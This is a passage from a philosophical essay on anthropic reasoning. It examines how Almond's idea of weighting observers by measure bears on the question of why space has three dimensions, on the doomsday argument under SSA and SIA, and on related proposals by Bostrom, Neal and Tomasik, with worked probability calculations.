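O'Brien also argues that people who deny that survival is evidence for many-worlds should, to be consistent, reject some popular explanations in cosmology. Small changes to the constants of physics would apparently have made life impossible. One explanation for why the constants allow life is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers can exist only in the hospitable ones. The philosopher Roger White objected that many universes make it likely that some universe is hospitable, but not that this one is. O'Brien points out that this is Papineau's argument applied to a universe instead of a survivor. Yet Papineau, Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace have shown sympathy for the explanation that White rejects.

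One could reply that the survivor existed before the experiment, whereas nobody existed before the constants were set. O'Brien thinks this also assumes a strong view of identity, because it treats the survivor and the earlier person as strictly the same.

The charge of inconsistency could also apply to Almond. In "Why Is Space 3D?", he explained the three dimensions of space by what observers need in order to exist. timtyler, a commenter under steven0461's post, pointed out that cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, can contain self-replicating patterns in two, three or four dimensions. He granted that it was unclear whether intelligence could evolve in these automata, but doubted that three dimensions were special.

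Another commenter, Nick_Tarleton, replied that there are further reasons to expect three dimensions if the laws of physics resemble ours, and linked to a paper by Tegmark. The best-known reason is that planetary orbits are stable in three dimensions but not in four or five. In n dimensions, gravity weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ⁻¹. A planet's sideways motion works against this pull, and its effect changes as 1/r³. In three dimensions, the pull changes only as 1/r², so if something nudges the planet inwards, the effect of its motion grows faster than the pull and the planet moves back out. In five dimensions, the pull changes as 1/r⁴, so the pull grows faster and the planet falls in. In four, the two change at the same rate and nothing restores the orbit.

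Silver (2026), in *Put on Your 4D Glasses*, lists stable orbits and stable atoms among several independent reasons for three dimensions. However, the orbit calculation rules out only higher numbers of dimensions. In two dimensions, gravity varies as 1/r and orbits are stable, so ruling out two dimensions takes a separate argument. Callender (2005), in *An Answer in Search of a Question*, reviews older objections to the orbit argument and adds three new ones, which he says also apply to recent proofs.

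timtyler's answer to Nick_Tarleton was that most universes are probably dead, so almost any drastic change to a living one will kill it. His example was the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that produces complex patterns. If you run the same rule in three dimensions, the patterns no longer survive, but this doesn't make two dimensions special. The objection is a good one, because the orbit argument changes the number of dimensions while keeping the rest of physics much the same. A commenter called rwallace tried to fill the gap by suggesting that most observers evolve under laws like ours, since cellular automata don't select for intelligence. He offered this only as a reasonable conjecture.

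Almond didn't defend his own essay, but he still thought an explanation based on observers would work. He found Tegmark's argument more convincing. Elsewhere, he suggested that this kind of explanation might account for why nature has any order at all.

I don't think this makes Almond inconsistent, although he would have to give up using our three dimensions as evidence for many universes. Suppose there are ten possible numbers of dimensions and only three-dimensional space can contain observers. On one theory, all ten universes exist with equal measure, and on the other, there is only one universe, with its number of dimensions chosen at random. If we apply Almond's reasoning about survival, the probability of finding yourself in three dimensions is 1/10 on both theories, so our three dimensions favour neither. But if you already believe in all ten universes for other reasons, you can still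 explain why you see three dimensions, because the other nine universes have no one in them.

This fits Almond's Principle of Modal Realism Equivalence. Modal realism is the view that every possible world is as real as ours. Under Almond's principle, whether modal realism is true makes no difference to how likely you are to be in any particular situation. He could therefore use the needs of observers to explain why our space has three dimensions, but he couldn't use the three dimensions as evidence that other universes exist.

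## What weighting by measure does to the doomsday argument

No known text by Almond applies measure to the doomsday argument, so any account of how the two relate is inferred from his work on other problems.

The doomsday argument depends on who is in your reference class, how much each member counts, and whether merely possible people count. Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* lists the reference class and the self-indication assumption (SIA) among the argument's hidden assumptions, but not the weight of each person. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) introduces equal weights. According to *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, this assumption sets your chance of having a particular birth rank at one divided by the number of observers.

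Almond's measure would replace the equal weights, but you would still need to choose a reference class before you could use it. In Olum's coin toss with the 990 chimpanzees, suppose a chimpanzee has a third of a human's measure. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, the probability of heads falls from 99% to about 97%. If they aren't, it is still 50%.

### Giving later people less weight

With weights, SSA makes the probability of your birth rank equal to your own weight divided by the total weight of everyone who ever lives:

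P(N | h) = w_N / W_h

Your own weight is the same whether humanity ends early (S, 200 billion births) or late (L, 200 trillion), so it cancels when you compare the two. Your birth rank is therefore W_L / W_S times as probable under S as under L, where W_S and W_L are the total weights under each.

Suppose the first 200 billion people each have a weight of 1 and everyone born later has a weight of w. The ratio is then 1 + 999w. Starting from the same 5% prior for S as before:

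| Weight of each later person | Ratio in favour of S | Probability of S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9,991 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 98.1% |
| 0.1 | 100.9 | 84.2% |
| 0.01 | 10.99 | 36.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.999 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |

A weight of 0.001 removes most of the shift, but a weight of 0.01 still makes early extinction seven times as probable as the ordinary evidence suggests. Weights above 1 make the argument stronger. The same calculation works for Almond's question about cryonics. Suppose cryonics would extend a life from 80 to 80,000 years, and each moment in the added years has a thousandth of the usual weight. Someone who gave cryonics an even chance should then lower it to about one in three. Without the reduced weight, they should lower it to about one in a thousand.

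It is a separate question whether Almond's view justifies such low weights. Splitting in the many-worlds interpretation does not justify them, even though later people live in branches with less measure. Almond explained that when a world splits, the new worlds share its measure, so the total stays the same. After ten two-way splits, each branch has 1/1,024 of the original measure, but there are 1,024 branches. A later generation therefore has as much measure across all its branches as an earlier one of the same size, if it exists in all of them.

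Hardware is a better reason to weight later people differently from us, since Almond thought that the way a mind is implemented affects its measure. If most later people are software, their weights could be well below ours on computers with little redundancy, or well above ours on computers with a lot of it. We can't tell from Almond's arguments which to expect, so the size of the doomsday shift would depend on how future computers are built.

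If later people live 1,000 times as long as we do, and each of their moments has a thousandth of the weight of one of ours, then each of their lives has the same total weight as one of ours. Anyone who counts observer-moments then gets 98% again.

### Bostrom's narrower reference classes

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom also moved from observers to observer-moments, but he used them to change the reference class, so that one person's moments no longer all have to belong to the same class. This change doesn't defeat the doomsday argument by itself, because escaping the argument depends on choosing a narrower class. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* finds that sampling observations instead of observers can make the argument "much sharper".

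For instance, your reference class might include only moments in which someone knows they are among the first 200 billion humans. If S and L contain equally many such moments, your birth rank favours neither. Tyrrell_McAllister, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *reference classes in the doomsday argument*, also thought Bostrom favoured classes that neutralise the argument. Bostrom accepted that the choice of class may always be partly subjective.

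Leaving later people out of the reference class has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. Almond's approach also allows any weight between zero and full, and his self-encrypting mind suggests an objection to Bostrom. If our descendants change gradually, any point at which they drop out of the class will look arbitrary.

Measure is more gradual than Bostrom's solution, but it also depends on something different. Bostrom's classes depend on what an observer-moment is like and what information it has, whereas Almond's measure depends on how easy a mind is to find in a physical object. A distant descendant who had nothing in common with you could have more measure than you do. Two people with exactly the same experiences could also have different measures, even though nothing they know could put them in different classes.

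Bostrom came closer to Almond in a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*. He argued that exactly duplicating a brain produces two experiences, which is Almond's side of the dispute with loqi. He also argued that the number can be a fraction when a computation runs on parts that are unreliable or only partly separate. Almond also allowed fractions, but they disagreed about where the fractions come from, since Bostrom did not think that thicker wires give more experience. The doomsday calculation could use Bostrom's fractions as weights just as easily as Almond's.

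### Counting possible people by weight

Under SIA, the weights make no difference, because the total weight of the people on each hypothesis cancels, just as their number did before:

P(h | N) ∝ (w_N / W_h) × W_h × P(h) = w_N × P(h)

Since your own weight is the same on both hypotheses, S stays at 5%. This holds only if you use the same weights for your existence as for your birth rank. If you counted people equally when applying SIA but gave later people a weight of 0.001 for birth rank, the probability of S would fall to about 0.01%, and you would have an argument that humanity is almost certain to last.

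Measure alone therefore favours neither SSA nor SIA. Some of Almond's other commitments seem to favour the SIA answer on doomsday, although he never drew that conclusion in any known text.

Almond defines measure as a share of interpretation algorithms. SSA divides your weight by the total weight of all observers, so every extra person makes your position less probable. But the algorithms that would find you still work if trillions of people are born later. If you use this share directly as the probability of being in your position, it is the same under S and L, so there is no doomsday shift. Almond's argument about quantum suicide similarly uses the survivor's measure without rescaling it to leave out the dead.

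His remark that measure is a density with no absolute numbers makes this less certain. If he means only that you can compare observers within one world, you have to divide by that world's total, and the shift returns. If he means that measure is a share of all algorithms, which fits the definition better, you can also compare observers across worlds.

His belief that every interpretation exists gives a stronger reason. Suppose short and long human histories both exist, with 5% and 95% of the measure. People with your birth rank live in both, and 5% of their measure is in the short histories, so even under SSA the probability that yours is short is 5%. Before you learn your birth rank, that probability is about 0.005%, as it is under SIA.

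SSA therefore gives 98% if only one history exists and 5% if both do. But under Almond's Principle of Modal Realism Equivalence, it should make no difference whether the other possible worlds are real. Someone who accepts this principle, and accepts that each history's measure should match its prior probability, has to give 5% in both cases. This is the clearest argument from Almond's views against the doomsday argument, and it doesn't require later people to have low weights.

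It also fits the way he justified induction, or predicting the future from the past. In LessWrong comments, Almond started from a reference class of possible worlds rather than observers, and removed the worlds clearly inconsistent with ours, such as those where the sun had never risen before. Both S and L are consistent with the 60 billion births so far. If you treat them as possible worlds his way, the number of people born afterwards gives no reason to prefer S.

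### Tomasik's alternatives to reference classes

Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* discusses a similar proposal by the statistician Radford Neal. Neal conditions on everything you know and asks how probable it is that someone exactly like you exists. If you are the 12th person ever born, that probability is about the same whether 15 people or 15 million will ever live.

Neal's method has trouble with very large universes. If the universe is big enough, someone with exactly your evidence exists whatever the laws of physics are, if only as a brain with false memories that formed by chance. Your evidence then can't favour one theory over another. Almond's universe, in which every interpretation exists, has this problem in an extreme form.

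Weighting by measure would let Almond keep Neal's answer to the doomsday argument without giving up ordinary science. Tomasik compares two theories on which every possible universe exists. One gives universes like ours 99% of the measure, and the other gives them 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since people like you exist on both theories, Neal's method can't distinguish them. If you treat measure as probability, as Almond did, your observations overwhelmingly favour the first theory.

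Tomasik's own proposal was to treat the physical stuff you observe as a random sample of all the physical stuff there is. If a history is divided into 1,000 equal slots and ten contain early humans, the chance of drawing an early human is 1% whether the other 990 contain their descendants or empty space, so there is no doomsday shift. Almond's definition has the same advantage because it doesn't divide by the number of observers either.

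Tomasik credits Adrian Hutter with finding the drawback of his rule. Suppose two theories predict the same people, but one adds 10¹⁰⁰ times as much lifeless space. Tomasik's rule treats the smaller universe as almost certain before anyone does an experiment. It also strongly favours a universe that collapses over one that expands forever and becomes mostly empty. Almond's view could have the same problem, depending on what his algorithms take as input, which is loqi's unanswered question. If they search random places in the universe, fewer of them will find you in a larger one.

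Tomasik also considered a rule much closer to Almond's, under which an observer's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that locates them. He counts this among the views that face a doomsday argument directly. Whether it does seems to depend on how the program works. If every position takes the same number of bits, picking one person from 200 billion takes about 37.5 bits, and picking one from 200 trillion takes about 47.5. The ten extra bits make your rank about 1,000 times less probable under L, which is the original doomsday shift.

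A program that counts from the first birth needs about 36 bits to reach person number 60 billion, however many people come later. If person n takes about log₂ n bits to find, their weight is proportional to 1/n, and the first 200 billion people have most of the total weight even under L. Dividing each person's weight by the total, as SSA requires, gives a ratio of only 1.26 in favour of S, which raises the probability of S from 5% to 6.2%.

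This is the best case for low weights on later people, but it depends on treating the first birth as a natural place to start counting. A program that counted backwards from the last birth would give the latest people the most weight. Tomasik dislikes the rule partly because it is arbitrary in this sort of way. For example, person number 1,000,000,000 would probably have more weight than person number 1,842,017,023 because the rounder number is easier to write down.

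In 2015, Tomasik concluded that most of his earlier reasoning was partly confused. He now thought that if several computers run exactly your algorithm, you are all of them, and there is no probability to divide among them. He took measure to indicate how much your choices affect, not where you should expect to be. *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) raised a related objection before Almond's LessWrong comments. It argues that treating measure as probability seems natural only because nobody has yet been able to copy minds. If Tomasik is right, the doomsday argument fails whatever the weights are, but so does Almond's use of measure to form expectations.

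Anyone who, like Almond, uses measure for both expectations and moral value faces a further danger. In Hutter's example, a coin has a 75% chance of landing heads. God creates one copy of you on heads and two on tails. All the copies make the same guess, and each gains one unit of welfare if it is correct. Guessing heads earns 0.75 units on average and guessing tails earns 0.5, so you should guess heads.

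SIA lowers the probability of heads to 60%, which still favours heads. But if you also credit yourself with both copies' winnings on tails, you count the second copy twice. Tails then seems to be worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units against 0.6 for heads, and you choose the worse guess. Almond supported evidential decision theory, with what he called "fairly major qualifications". On that theory, you treat your own choice as evidence about what your copies will choose, so you would naturally credit yourself with their winnings. Weighting copies by measure wouldn't prevent this double counting.

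### Can weighted SSA avoid the strange cases?

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that SIA's rivals have to accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. This objection still partly applies to weighted SSA. If later people have any weight at all, W_L is larger than W_S and the probability of S goes up. But a rise from 5% to 9.5% is much easier to accept than a rise to 98%.

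The stranger conclusions are harder to avoid. In one of Bostrom's stories, Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past their cave. If they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Under SSA, it would then be extraordinarily unlikely that they are the first two people, so Adam can be confident that the deer will come.

Suppose the ordinary chance of a deer is one in 10,000 and there would be two billion descendants. With equal weights, Adam should be 99.999% sure of his deer. If each descendant has a weight of only 0.001, he should still be 99% sure. That weight nearly removed our own doomsday shift, but it barely lowers Adam's confidence because his descendants would outnumber him by so much more. Each descendant's weight would have to be about one in a billion to remove most of his shift.

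Combining measure with SSA also creates a version of the story that needs no descendants. In this version, a mind running on a computer has a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and it resolves to add enormous redundancy to its hardware if it loses. Its moments before the draw have a total measure of 1, and its moments afterwards have a total measure of 1 if it wins and a million if it loses. If the mind treats itself as a weighted random sample of its own moments, it is about 500,000 times as likely to find itself before the draw if it is going to win as if it is going to lose. Its plan should therefore raise its confidence of winning from 0.1% to about 99.8%.

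With equal weights, the mind would have the same number of moments either way, so it would have no reason to expect a win. The absurd result also disappears under SIA, or if you use measure as a probability without dividing by the total. Someone who accepts Almond's weights therefore has another reason not to combine them with SSA.

But SIA has its own doomsday argument, which Tomasik thinks may be weaker. It starts from the Great Filter, the idea that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very unlikely, since we see no such civilisations. SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilisations reach our stage. If many do and almost none go on to spread, the unlikely step is probably still ahead of us. Giving later people less weight does not weaken this argument, because the argument depends on how many people there are at our own stage.
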